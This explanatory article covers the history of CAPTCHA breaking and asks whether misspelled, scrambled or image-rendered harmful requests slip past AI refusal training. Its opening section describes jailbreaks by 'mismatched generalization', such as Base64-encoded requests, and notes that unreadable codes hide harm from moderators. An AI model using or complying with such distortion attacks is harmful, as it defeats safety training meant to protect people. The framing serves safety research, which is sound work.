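# Distortions that people read easily as a test of AI safety training

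## CAPTCHAs, safety training and the question that joins them

A CAPTCHA is an automatic test that most people pass and current computer programs fail. In the best-known kind, a website visitor types out some warped letters. It worked because people easily read misspelled, scrambled and oddly drawn text, and for years programs could not. AI models can now read much of that text too, and their developers train them to refuse harmful requests. If a model understands a harmful request that is misspelled, scrambled or drawn as a picture, does it still refuse?

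A harmless sentence such as *The library opens at nine on Saturday* can be distorted as text or as an image. Scrambling the inner letters of the longer words gives *The lbirray oenps at nnie on Staudray*. An image can show the original sentence with its letters slanted, stretched and set along a wavy line.

People and models both read undistorted text easily, and a harmful request typed that way usually fails. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives a baseline from prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests when it ran without standing instructions, and to 99.53% in the company's chat product, which adds such instructions. It declined 0% and 0.34%, respectively, of harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects. The grading was strict, and many of the failures were responses that declined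 the request itself but then gave related practical detail.

The scrambled version is a bit harder to read. According to an internet meme, the order of the inner letters hardly matters as long as the first and last stay put. The meme wrongly attributes this claim to Cambridge University, as *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) points out. People can read such text, and *Word Form Matters* (2025) attributes this to the overall form of the word and to context (after "the library opens at", a reader already expects a time). The same paper cites work from 2023 in which GPT-4 accurately rebuilt heavily scrambled words. Models still lose some accuracy, though. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one word in ten across four sets of reasoning problems. GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 85.8% when they swapped neighbouring letters,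 and to 81.5% when they imitated keyboard slips. With keyboard slips, accuracy was lower still, at 75.8%, when the model could reason at length before answering. So a model can mostly read the scrambled sentence, but these tests don't show whether it would refuse a harmful request in that form, because every task in them was harmless.

Chong (2026), in *Perceptual Gaps*, shows that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer recent models, correctly read distorted-text CAPTCHAs like the wavy image. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, tested seven models on 18 types of CAPTCHA. The models reliably solved those that mainly require recognition, at about the cost and speed of a person, but found puzzles that need precise pointing or several steps of spatial reasoning much harder. Here too, the answer to the first two questions is yes, and the question about refusal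 is open.

### What a CAPTCHA tests

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The need for such a test was clear by November 1999, when the website Slashdot polled its readers on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote programs to vote for their school, and MIT students did the same. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. *CAPTCHA*, the 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues that formally defined the idea, describes the poll. By then, Yahoo! used their design to protect its free email service, requiring anyone who wanted an account to read a distorted word.

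They wanted distortions that a program can apply and that people "can easily undo". They added that the idea isn't specific to images, and that speech or music would work as well. A readable distortion, as the term is used here, is almost the same thing. It changes the form of a message without changing its meaning, and most people can undo it easily.

The word *current* also matters, because a CAPTCHA holds only against the programs of its day. Von Ahn and colleagues saw a gain even if a program broke the test, since that program would have solved a useful problem in AI. Programs can now read most distorted text. But unlike optical character readers, these programs also take instructions from the text they read.

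### How text and images get into a model

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. Software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, often words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The model then repeatedly predicts the next token until it has produced an answer. A common word such as *library* may well be a single token. *Lbirray* isn't on the list, so the tokenizer splits it into fragments, perhaps *l*, *bir* and *ray*, that have nothing to do with libraries.

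This is why a typo that a person barely notices can be a large event inside a model. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared replacing characters with dropping whole words, at the same rate of corruption. The replaced characters disturbed the sequence of tokens four to ten times as much. For a human reader it is surely the other way round, as a missing word can take part of the meaning with it. (The count of disturbed tokens is not everything. Tao and colleagues also found that, for an equal disturbance, losing a content word shifts a model's internal picture of the sentence more than respelling one does.)

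Models handle the fragments surprisingly well, and larger models do better. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) fed models school arithmetic problems with every character as its own token, a format they would rarely have seen in training. Qwen3-32B still solved 93.0%, compared with 95.6% under normal tokenization. The smallest model in the same family, about a fiftieth of the size, dropped from 58.9% to 24.0%.

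A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, processes the wavy image differently from typed text. Typically, one part of the model divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the language model processes alongside the text tokens. The words in the picture never pass through the tokenizer. The same sentence can therefore have two quite different internal forms, and a habit the model learned on one may not carry over to the other.

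### What safety training adds, and where it may stop

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from an enormous and varied body of text, much of it from the public internet and some of it containing typos. The model gets nearly all its abilities from this stage. The second stage trains it to follow instructions, answer helpfully and refuse requests that would do harm. Anthropic, for instance, describes this stage as fitting the model's behaviour to the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Safety training is the part of this stage that teaches the model which requests to refuse and which to answer. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what safety training taught it to refuse.

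*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is *competing objectives*, in which a prompt may set the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. The second, *mismatched generalization*, is the one relevant to distorted text. It occurs when an input falls outside the range of the safety training but inside the much wider range of the pretraining, so the model can understand and answer the input but has not learned to refuse it.

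Their leading example was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn it well enough in pretraining to follow instructions written in it. Safety training probably includes nothing so unnatural, so models aren't taught to refuse requests written that way. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow Base64 instructions at all, so it did not have this weakness. GPT-4 had it because it was capable enough to follow them, and it did so with fewer safeguards than it showed on plain text.

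Wei and colleagues therefore argued for *safety-capability parity*, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model itself. A filter that cannot decode Base64 will let through a harmful message in Base64, and by the same logic a filter that reads only typed text will let through a harmful message in a picture. They argued that making models larger does not help by itself, because safety training may not cover the new abilities.

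They presented this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it was indirect because the companies had not published their training data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates it in nearly the same terms, saying that safety training uses comparatively little data and tends to pick up whatever patterns that data happens to contain. The hypothesis doesn't specify how far safety training generalizes, but it seems to generalize fairly far. The high rate of harmless responses in Anthropic's test is an average over languages as different as Arabic, Korean and Russian. A misspelled English sentence also seems much closer to ordinary English than Base64 does. Refusals could plausibly survive a few typos and fail on stranger distortions, but only measurement can show where they start to fail.

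### The possible outcomes

Putting the three questions together gives five cases.

| Outcome | People read it | The model reads it | A harmful request in this form | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reads it | No | No | Tests nothing about refusal | Text blurred beyond recovery |
| Only people read it (the CAPTCHA case) | Yes | No | Tests nothing about refusal | Warped letters, for the programs of 2003 |
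| Both read it and refusal holds | Yes | Yes | The model refuses | Plain typing, nearly always |
| Both read it and refusal fails (the case of interest) | Yes | Yes | The model complies | A readable distortion that safety training does not cover |
| Only the model reads it | No | Yes | The model may refuse or comply | Base64 |

In the top two rows a model may well produce no harmful answer, but this is not evidence that its safety training worked, because the model failed to interpret the request. Wei and colleagues labeled such outcomes "unclear" and counted them neither as refusals nor as successful attacks.

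Some distortions still work as CAPTCHAs, in that people can read them and models can't, but there are fewer than before. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 harmless images that each overlaid two texts, one in thin, sharp outline and one in soft shading. At full size, their ten human participants read the shaded text in 96.3% of cases. None of the six models tested, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, got above 1%, even when told what to look for. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, cut up and recombined Chinese characters and overlaid the two halves of English words. People read all of them, while the models of that year scored at most about 5% on the Chinese and 20% on the English. Every model Chong tested failed on all 500 samples of ASCII art, in which letters are built from typed symbols,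 although Chong expects most people to be able to read them.

İncidelen and colleagues then shrank the same images to 64 by 64 pixels. At that size, neither people nor models could read the outlined text (0% for both), but both could easily read the shaded text (98.7% for people and between 93.7% and 100% for the models). One set of pictures thus gives the table examples of "neither reads it", "only people read it" and "both read it", depending on the image size and which text is being read. The study was small, with ten people and one style of lettering, but the gaps are very large.

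So a distortion's place in the table depends on the conditions and the model, and it changes as models improve. Base64 moved from "neither reads it" with GPT-3.5 Turbo to "only the model reads it" with GPT-4. Wavy letters have left the CAPTCHA row. When models learn to read a distortion in that row, it moves to one of the two rows below, depending on their safety training.

### Why ask that people can read it?

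Base64 already shows that refusals can fail on a form the model understands. Human readers mainly add a standard for what the model should have noticed. If a human moderator would see the harm in a misspelled request at a glance, nobody can excuse the model's answer by saying that the meaning was unclear. This standard is harder to apply to codes, because Wei and colleagues note that even skilled human labelers may struggle to judge disguised inputs without help. The people who write and grade safety training examples could have handled a readable distortion without any tools.

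*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), which tests models with harmful requests rewritten in literary and scholarly styles, argues that a safe model should refuse because it understands what the user is after, rather than because the wording looks familiar. Readable distortions test this fairly directly because they change only the surface of a request, so the clean version serves as a comparison. If a model refuses the clean version but complies with the distorted one, and harmless tasks show that it understands the distorted form, then its refusal depended at least partly on the surface.

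A developer could have a model refuse all messages in Base64 and few users would mind, but refusing all messages with misspellings would shut out hasty typists, many people with dyslexia and people writing in a second language. The model has to keep answering harmless messages that are misspelled or similarly distorted, so it has to tell them apart from harmful ones.

People vary in what they can read. Von Ahn and colleagues warned that success on a CAPTCHA may depend on a person's first language or on a disability such as colour blindness, and the same warning applies to any claim that a distortion is readable.

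A more serious limit is that only the model has to understand the request, since the attacker already knows what it says. A code that no moderator could read works just as well, and perhaps better, because a person who glances at the conversation will see nothing wrong. Testing with distortions that people can read therefore finds the failures that are hardest to excuse, which may not be the most dangerous ones. A model that reliably refused harmful requests in every readable distortion might still comply with harmful requests written in Base64.

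## How distorted-letter CAPTCHAs were broken, 1997 to 2017

In 1997 people were using programs to submit web addresses in bulk to the search engine AltaVista. Researchers at DEC, the computer company that ran it, built what was in effect the first CAPTCHA to block them. Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005), in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, date the whole line of work from that test. ("Human interaction proof" was another name for a CAPTCHA.)

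The tests that followed only had to stop fairly weak software. Off-the-shelf character readers, made to turn scanned documents into text, worked well on clean print but made mistakes when letters were bent or crossed by a few stray lines, so designers added both. Chellapilla and colleagues point out that letters also had practical advantages: people practise reading from childhood, every character has its own key, and eight random characters give more than a trillion possible answers.

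Yahoo!'s distorted-word test, EZ-Gimpy, showed a single English word against a cluttered, textured background. Its harder relative, Gimpy, overlaid ten words in pairs and asked for any three of them, which some people also found hard. Mori and Malik had broken both by the end of 2002. *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA* describes how they adapted a general method for recognizing objects in photographs rather than improving a document reader. Finding letters and joining them into a word is much like finding hands, feet, elbows and a face and joining them into a person, and photographs are also full of clutter. Their program named the word in 176 of 191 EZ-Gimpy images (92%), taking a few seconds per image. It passed Gimpy 33% of the time, which is about the rate expected for a program that reads a single word correctly 70% of the time and must read three.

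Even a 33% success rate is enough to defeat a CAPTCHA, because a program can try thousands of times. Chellapilla and colleagues used the economics of spam to work out what a useful test would need. A CAPTCHA at sign-up added at most 0.002 cents to the cost of each message, while the lowest estimate of what a spammer earned per message was 0.0025 cents. They concluded that programs should succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts and that people should succeed about 90% of the time. EZ-Gimpy failed this standard even against blind guessing, which would succeed about once in 561 tries because the test used only about 561 words. Researchers later came to see the standard as too ambitious, as Kopp, Nikl and Holeňa (2017) note, and many settled on counting a scheme as broken if programs could solve it 1% of the time.

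### Finding the letters and naming them

Reading a distorted word involves two tasks. *Segmentation* is finding where each character is, in the right order, and *recognition* is identifying each one. People very likely do both at once without noticing the difference. For programs of the early 2000s, success at breaking a CAPTCHA depended largely on which of the two tasks it made difficult.

In 2004 Chellapilla and Simard, in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, attacked six schemes then in use on commercial websites. For each scheme they labelled 2,500 images by hand and wrote a small custom program to find the letters. They then identified the letters with a convolutional neural network, which applies the same learned pattern detectors across an image and so tolerates a letter that is slightly off-centre. If the program finds all the letters with probability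 *s*, and the network identifies each one correctly with probability *r*, the attack solves a puzzle of *n* letters with probability *s* × *r*ⁿ. For the email service Mailblocks, that gives 0.888 × 0.959⁷, or 66.2%.

| Scheme | All letters found | Each letter named correctly | Average length | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
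| Yahoo!, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo!, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.2 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

The program got past even the two strongest schemes about once in 20 attempts, nearly 500 times the rate the Microsoft researchers thought safe. The column for naming letters hardly varies, while the column for finding them ranges from 10% to 95%. Chellapilla and Simard concluded that most of the schemes were recognition tasks, because finding the letters was easy. Google's was an exception because its letters often touched.

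The two Yahoo! rows are worth a second look. In August 2004 the company replaced English words on textured backgrounds with random letters and digits crossed by lines and arcs. That took away the help that people get from knowing the word, and yet the program solved the new version more often than the old one. (It never used the dictionary, so it had nothing to lose from the change. An attacker who did use the dictionary would have lost something.)

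Finding letters was much harder than recognizing them because a program has to try many positions, most of which contain no letter. It must reject everything that is not a letter, and such things are far too varied to cover in training. If it ends up with 20 candidates for eight real characters, there are 125,970 ways to choose eight of them. Chellapilla and Simard used this difficulty to design a CAPTCHA with added arcs that looked like pieces of letters, and Microsoft put a similar version on its Hotmail sign-up page.

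Despite the false letters, the 38 people in a test by Chellapilla and colleagues read over 91% of the characters correctly in one version and over 89% in a more crowded one. But a visitor has to get all eight characters right. If errors were independent, 91% accuracy per character would mean passing about 47% of the time. Errors usually cluster in a few bad images, so the true pass rate was probably higher, but it could still have been well short of the 90% the researchers wanted.

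### People against a network, one letter at a time

Even if finding the letters was the hard part, distorting each one might still have given some protection. In 2005, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, which compared people with a neural network. The team showed each character alone in a box, so neither the people nor the network had to locate it. They varied seven kinds of distortion from very easy to unreadable, and the strongest went well beyond what any website would use.

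The 44 participants worked at a large software company. They were 21 to 58 years old and had normal or corrected vision. They saw ten characters to a screen and typed their answers at their own pace, averaging 19 seconds per screen. The researchers trained the network on 90,000 characters with the distortion in question and tested it on 10,000 others. They left out I, O, Q, 0 and 1, which are easy to confuse even in clean print.

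| Distortion | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Local warp: ripples about as wide as a pen stroke | Very accurate up to level 40, poor from level 60 | Above 99.5% up to level 60, over 96% at level 80 |
| Global warp: bending and stretching of the whole letter | Gradual decline, always above 85% | Slightly better than people |
| Thin arcs drawn across the letter | Accurate at medium density, then a quick fall | Above 95% throughout |
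| Thick arcs drawn across the letter | Rapid fall | A large fall too, but a smaller one |
| Thick arcs beside the letter | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Thin arcs in the background colour, cutting into the letter | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Thick arcs in the background colour | Mild fall at high density | Almost unchanged |

At level 60 of local warp (first row), people read poorly, while the network made about one mistake in 200. People did not do better than the network on any kind of distortion. Thick arcs across the letter hurt both because they left little of it to read. At the highest density of arcs, the network misidentified about a third of the characters.

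Designers had chosen global warp to foil software that compared each letter with a stored template, and local warp to foil software that looked at stroke thickness or at serifs, the small feet on printed letters. They expected people to be flexible enough to read the letters anyway. But a network trained on distorted examples can learn whatever features survive the distortion, so it doesn't depend on a template or on serifs. A website that turned up the warp to keep such programs out would shut out its customers before it stopped the programs.

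The comparison favoured the network, which had been trained on 90,000 examples of the distortion used in the test, while the people had little or no practice with it. The study is therefore weak evidence that machines had become better readers in general, and ordinary document software still failed on the same images. But it is strong evidence about security, because an attacker can train a network on a website's own distortions, while the website has no way to train its visitors. If anything, the general public would probably have done worse than these participants, who were of working age and mostly had degrees.

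### Where people stop reading

Chellapilla and colleagues ran a second set of tests that shows how people's reading fails as a distortion gets stronger. They gave eight-character strings to groups of 76, 29 and 38 employees. In the first group, 73 people read the undistorted string perfectly and the other three missed one letter each, probably by mistyping. Shifting letters or rotating them by up to 45 degrees left accuracy at 99% or more, and stretching or squeezing them by up to half left it at 98% or more. None of these changes made the letters hard for programs to read either.

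People's accuracy fell more abruptly with warps. It stayed very high up to level 45 of local warp but was very poor from level 70. Global warp reduced accuracy only a little up to level 270, but greatly beyond that. When thick arcs in the background colour cut through the letters, accuracy was above 95% with 27 arcs and above 80% with 45, but below 25% with 54. Designers therefore had little room to strengthen these distortions, since a slight increase can make text that people read easily nearly unreadable.

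These curves are less precise than the number of participants suggests. The researchers showed everyone the same single image at each level, so one unusually easy or hard image could shift a whole point on the curve. This may explain why the two sets of tests disagree. People read strings crossed by thin arcs with above 90% accuracy at all but the highest number of arcs, but in the single-letter study their accuracy fell quickly well before the top of the range.

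### Crowded letters, and solvers that need no cuts

Designers took the advice and moved the difficulty from recognizing letters to locating them. They pushed letters together until they touched or overlapped, and ran lines through the gaps. This worked reasonably well for some years. In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) attacked a range of schemes that used such techniques. Only Google's own scheme and reCAPTCHA, a widely used service that Google had bought, were not broken.

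Each attack worked on only one CAPTCHA design. The program that found the letters had to be written by hand, and it relied on details such as the colour of the ink or the thickness of the lines. A website could therefore respond to an attack by changing its images slightly, and the attacker had to start again. Breaking a scheme could still be profitable. According to Jefferson Public Radio (2017), Ticketmaster sued a technology company in the 2000s for getting past its CAPTCHA and buying tickets on a massive scale.

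The solution was to separate the letters and recognize them in a single step. Suppose a smudged shape could be an *m* or an *r* touching an *n*. A rule about gaps can't determine which it is, but a program can try both readings, check how closely each piece resembles a real letter, and keep the reading that best fits the whole string. Chellapilla and Simard had outlined this approach in 2004, though they had no results for it at the time. They proposed running the recognizer at every position, collecting everything that looked like a letter, and choosing the most probable combination from left to right.

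Ten years later, *The End is Nigh*, by Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, described a solver that located and identified letters in a single process and needed no hand-written step for each scheme. With the same settings throughout, it solved about 33% of reCAPTCHA images and 5% of Yahoo!'s. It also solved about 39% of images from the Chinese search engine Baidu and 51% from the broadcaster CNN, both of which used lines as well as crowding. These rates were lower than the 92% of 2002, but the puzzles were much harder and every rate was above 1%. *A simple generic attack on text captchas* reports a similar result for schemes from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo!, Amazon and others, with success rates of 5% to 77% and an average time of under 15 seconds per puzzle on a standard desktop computer.

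Changing a CAPTCHA's design no longer protected a website for long. Under the old method, a new font or kind of line could make months of an attacker's work useless, but a general solver needed only new examples.

### Google's house-number network

Google had meanwhile broken its own CAPTCHA almost completely, as a by-product of making maps. Its Street View cars had photographed house numbers all over the world, and the company wanted to read them automatically. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) trained one deep network to read the whole number directly from the pixels, with no separate step for finding the digits.

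The network looks at the picture *X* and gives a probability for each possible length *L* of the number, and another for each possible digit *S*ᵢ at each position. The probability of a particular answer *s*₁…*s*ₙ is then the product

P(*L* = *n* | *X*) × P(*S*₁ = *s*₁ | *X*) × … × P(*S*ₙ = *s*ₙ | *X*),

and the answer with the highest product wins. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of the number 175 next to the edge of a door, which looks a little like a fourth digit. In their idealized figures the network gives 0.9 to a length of three and 0.09 to a length of four. It gives 0.9 to each of the digits 1, 7 and 5, and 0.2 to a final 1. So "175" scores 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and "1751" scores 0.09 × 0.9³ × 0.2, about 0.013. The network disposes of the door without ever drawing a box around a digit.

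Networks with more layers read the numbers better, and making a shallow network larger did not give the same result. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that the early layers learned to find and separate the digits and the later layers identified them. If so, the network learned to do segmentation without being explicitly programmed for it.

They then trained a slightly different version on millions of images from the hardest category of reCAPTCHA. It transcribed 99.8% of 100,000 test images correctly, counting only fully correct answers. Google (2014) publicized the result on its security blog that April. One reader there could not read the sample images and added that "last time I checked I was a human". Another reported passing reCAPTCHA about 90% of the time and concluded that a computer now had a better chance of passing.

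The gap between 99.8% and the 33% that Bursztein and colleagues reached on reCAPTCHA has a lot to do with access to labelled data, although the two tests may have used different images, so the figures may not be directly comparable. Google had millions of its own images with the answers attached, while an outsider would have had to collect and label them. Outsiders could instead generate imitation puzzles, whose answers they would already know. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) reports that networks trained only on such imitations broke real styles quickly and accurately. The networks were brittle when images departed from the style they had trained on, and the remedy was to make the generator more varied.

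### Five examples of each letter

Unlike these networks, people can read a new style of lettering without any training. Vicarious, a small AI company in California, tried to close this gap with a model based partly on ideas about the visual part of the brain. The company announced in 2013 that the model could break CAPTCHAs and published the details in *Science* in 2017.

The model learns what letters look like and then searches for the set of letters that best explains the picture, rather than mapping pixels directly to answers. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) describe the main ideas in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*. The model stores a letter's outline separately from its surface, much as a person can recognize a banana painted in rainbow colours. It builds outlines from smaller parts, with links between neighbouring parts that keep a contour continuous. Where two letters overlap,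 it assigns each edge to one of them, and a stroke assigned to one letter no longer counts as evidence for the other. The model finds the letters, identifies them and resolves the overlaps in a single calculation.

Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that a single model solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHA, 64.4% of BotDetect, 57.4% of Yahoo! and 57.1% of PayPal CAPTCHAs. Tuning the model for one style raised its success rate to as much as 90%. The general version was still less accurate than people, who solved the same kind of reCAPTCHA 87.4% of the time, according to the news service Inside Science.

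Unlike earlier systems, the Vicarious model needed very little training data. For reCAPTCHA it learned from five clean examples of each character and no CAPTCHAs, as the German computing newsletter GI-Radar reported. For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the type Google had used. It reached 89.9%, slightly above the human rate, but needed 2.3 million images. Its accuracy fell severely when the letters stood a little further apart, while the Vicarious model remained accurate. Most people would hardly notice the extra space, which ought to make reading easier.

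### What a new distortion cost each side

In 2005, Chellapilla and colleagues described a "sweet spot" of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for programs. They warned that it might not exist, and expected it to shrink because programs would improve and people would not. Designers kept adding distortions in the following years, but these generally hindered people more than they hindered retrained programs.

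The evidence for this is firmest for warps and arcs on single letters, where the Microsoft team tested people and networks on the same characters. Even there, it isn't true of every distortion. Some kinds of arc troubled neither people nor the network, and tilting or shifting a letter was never enough on its own to make people do worse than the network. Nobody seems to have run such a careful comparison for crowded letters. The closest is on reCAPTCHA, where people scored 87.4% and the specialized networks scored 89.9% and 99.8%, but each test used different images.

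Microsoft's false letters stopped the programs of 2004, and slightly wider spacing lowered the accuracy of a network in 2017 that had just outscored people. Changes like these made the text little or no harder for people to read, and each one worked until an attacker retrained or otherwise adapted the program. Adapting took less work by the end of the two decades. In 2004 it required 2,500 hand-labelled images and a custom program for each scheme. By 2017 an attacker could generate the training images or use just a few clean letters.

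When Goodfellow and colleagues at Google published the 99.8% result, they wrote that it did not make reCAPTCHA as a whole less effective, because the service already judged visitors by many other cues and used the distorted text mainly to get them to interact with the page.

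## Image puzzles, hidden checks and AI agents, 2014 to 2026

In December 2014 Google released reCAPTCHA v2, in which many visitors only had to tick a box beside the words "I'm not a robot". If other cues about a visitor were inconclusive, a grid of photographs appeared, and the visitor had to pick out every one that showed, say, a bus. Google's own neural network could already read distorted words, but people still seemed better at finding a half-hidden bus in a street scene.

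That advantage was brief. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) lists researchers' success rates on photograph puzzles. In 2016 Sivakorn and colleagues used ready-made services that label photographs to solve 70.78% of reCAPTCHA's image challenges and 83.5% of Facebook's. In 2020 Hossen and colleagues reached 83.25% on reCAPTCHA, at about 20 seconds a puzzle, with an object detector (a network trained to find particular kinds of object in a picture). In 2024 Plesner and colleagues trained a newer detector on 14,000 reCAPTCHA images and passed every session.

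The puzzles were easier for programs because they used so few kinds of object. The reCAPTCHA images that Salman and Bicakci collected fall into 16 categories, one of which is "other". To pass, a detector only has to recognize buses, crosswalks, hydrants and a dozen other things, so it doesn't need a general ability to interpret street scenes.

### Scoring visitors out of sight

In October 2018 Google released reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle. It observes how a visitor uses the site and gives the website a score between 0 and 1. The website decides how to respond to a low score, for example by asking for confirmation by email. Google presented this mainly as a way to stop interrupting people, but there was another good reason for it, since a puzzle that programs solve 70% of the time protects very little. Many sites have kept v2 because it is easy to install and visibly checks the visitor.

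A hidden score depends on whether a visitor behaves like the site's usual visitors, which a CAPTCHA in the original sense did not measure. A person with unusual habits or software could do badly on it. Plesner's team saw the effect of hidden scoring even in v2. Their solver had to solve a median of two puzzles per session when it had an ordinary user's browsing record and lifelike mouse movements. The median rose to five without the browsing record and to 13 without mouse movement. The solver used the same detector each time, so the extra puzzles presumably came from the hidden checks.

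Salman and Bicakci had less difficulty with a solver that reads the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard as a person does. It passed all 100 sessions on Google's public demonstration page and solved 87.9% of the 206 puzzles at the first attempt. But a demonstration page has nothing to protect, and a ticket seller might well set stricter limits.

Behaviour checks are hard for outsiders to evaluate, because the scoring rules are secret and only the vendor knows which visitors it turned away. Most of the solving rates in the rest of this history don't help, because they come from puzzles that researchers extracted from real websites or made themselves.

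### How people compare

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, measured how quickly and accurately people solve the CAPTCHAs that websites use. They recruited 1,400 participants online, who solved 14,000 puzzles in total. People took 9 to 15 seconds on distorted text and got 50% to 84% right, depending on the setting, while bots took under a second and got 99.8% right. People scored 81% on reCAPTCHA's photograph grids and bots scored 85%, at similar speeds.

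The team measured the people but took the bots' figures from earlier papers, each of which used its own puzzles. The 99.8% figure matches the result of Google's own network, which was trained on data that outsiders lacked. A four-point gap on the photographs is therefore weak evidence of whether people or bots are better at them. The difference hardly matters to a website, because no pass mark will admit most people and keep out bots that score about as well.

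### General models on 20 kinds of puzzle

Websites had meanwhile added puzzles that require more than recognition, such as dragging a piece into place, clicking icons in a given order or adding up dice. Attackers gained vision-language models, which can attempt any of these puzzles from the picture and the instruction, without a detector built for the purpose.

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 225 puzzles of 20 types. It leaves out distorted text and plain image classification, which simple programs could already solve. People passed 93.3% of the time. The researchers also tested nine models as web browser agents, which look at screenshots and decide where to click, drag or type. OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 40% in a run that cost $66.40. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25%, and the older o1 only 5%. Each agent tried one puzzle of each type, so a single lucky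 answer was worth about five points. The order of the weaker models therefore means little, but the gap between the models and people is too large to be luck.

Nearly every agent could pick out an animal, and most could recognize or match simple images. On the sliding puzzle, o3 identified the goal but could not line up the piece. On one object-matching puzzle, it relied on the image file names and the text in the page's code instead of the pictures.

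In *COGNITION*, Wang and colleagues tested models on 18 of the 20 puzzle types without a browser, using 378 puzzles, about 20 of each type. Each model received the picture and the instruction and only had to return an answer, such as a number or the coordinates of a click. They tested six models, which the paper counts as seven because GPT-5.1 ran at two settings. The average score was 42.3% with the website's own instructions and 43.4% with instructions tailored to each puzzle. GPT-5 scored highest, at 60.7%.

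Those averages hide a wide split. Eleven types had average scores above 40%, which the researchers took as the mark of a broken CAPTCHA. The reason for so low a bar is that websites usually allow several tries. If a model solves a puzzle with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, its chance of passing within three is

1 − (1 − *p*)³,

which is 78% for *p* = 0.4 and 94% for *p* = 0.6. Most of the study's three-try rates come from this formula rather than from actual repeated attempts. The easy types included picking out animals, matching objects and following a path to see where it leads. Each success on them cost less than ten cents. That is no bargain, as services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs charge between half a cent and two cents.

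Six types stayed below 20%:

- clicking icons in a given order
- placing a dot at the end of a path
- picking the largest of several areas
- adding up dice
- choosing the squares of a grid that contain an object
- matching an object's rotation to a reference

Choosing squares is similar to the reCAPTCHA task, which specialized detectors had done well for years. A type of puzzle can therefore be hard for general models but not for specialized programs.

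GPT-5 sometimes explained the right method for a puzzle and still got the answer wrong. On one dice puzzle it stated the rule correctly and listed the dice panel by panel, but arrived at 92 when the answer was 69. On another puzzle it described how to trace a car's path to its end, then chose a point more than 700 pixels away. It also named icons in the right order but clicked 40 to 300 pixels off. Two worked examples raised its score on rotation puzzles from 0% to 50% but lowered its score on grid squares from 30% to 0%. On the grid squares, the model kept describing the street festival in the example picture instead of the picture it had to solve.

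Letting GPT-5 remember its failed attempts and change its approach barely helped. Its three-try success averaged 24.4% across nine difficult types, compared with the 21.0% calculated from the formula. With only five rounds per type, that difference could easily be chance. The researchers also tried 80 puzzles from other sources that involve counting and relations between objects, and no model scored above 17% on any kind.

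The researchers then rebuilt one of the easiest puzzle types. The visitor had to click on each of an animal's visible eyes, to within 15 pixels, instead of choosing the animal's picture. GPT-5's score fell from over 95% to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 23.3%. Some models clicked on a second eye when the animal was in profile and only one was visible. The researchers argue that pointing at eyes comes naturally to people. That seems right, although clicking within 15 pixels could be fiddly on a small phone.

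### Seeing the answer and entering it

These failures may come partly from trouble using a web page, as well as from perception. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested in both studies, and it scored 25% when it had to operate the page itself and 50% to 57% when it only had to state the answer. Wang and colleagues think perception is the bottleneck, since no tool can click the right spot if the model has chosen the wrong one. That explanation fits their own test, which had no page to operate.

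The comparison is rough. *COGNITION* left out two puzzle types that depend heavily on interaction, dragging a slider and holding down a button. Gemini failed both in the browser, and without them its browser score would be five out of 18, or 28%, still only about half its score outside the browser. The two studies may also have used different versions of the model, and one puzzle per type is a very small sample. Even so, having to operate the page probably lowered the agents' scores considerably.

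Pointing falls somewhere between the two. A model that describes the right icon and then gives coordinates 200 pixels away has in some sense seen it but can't locate it precisely. People rarely notice this step because they look at the target while moving the mouse.

### Training on the hard types

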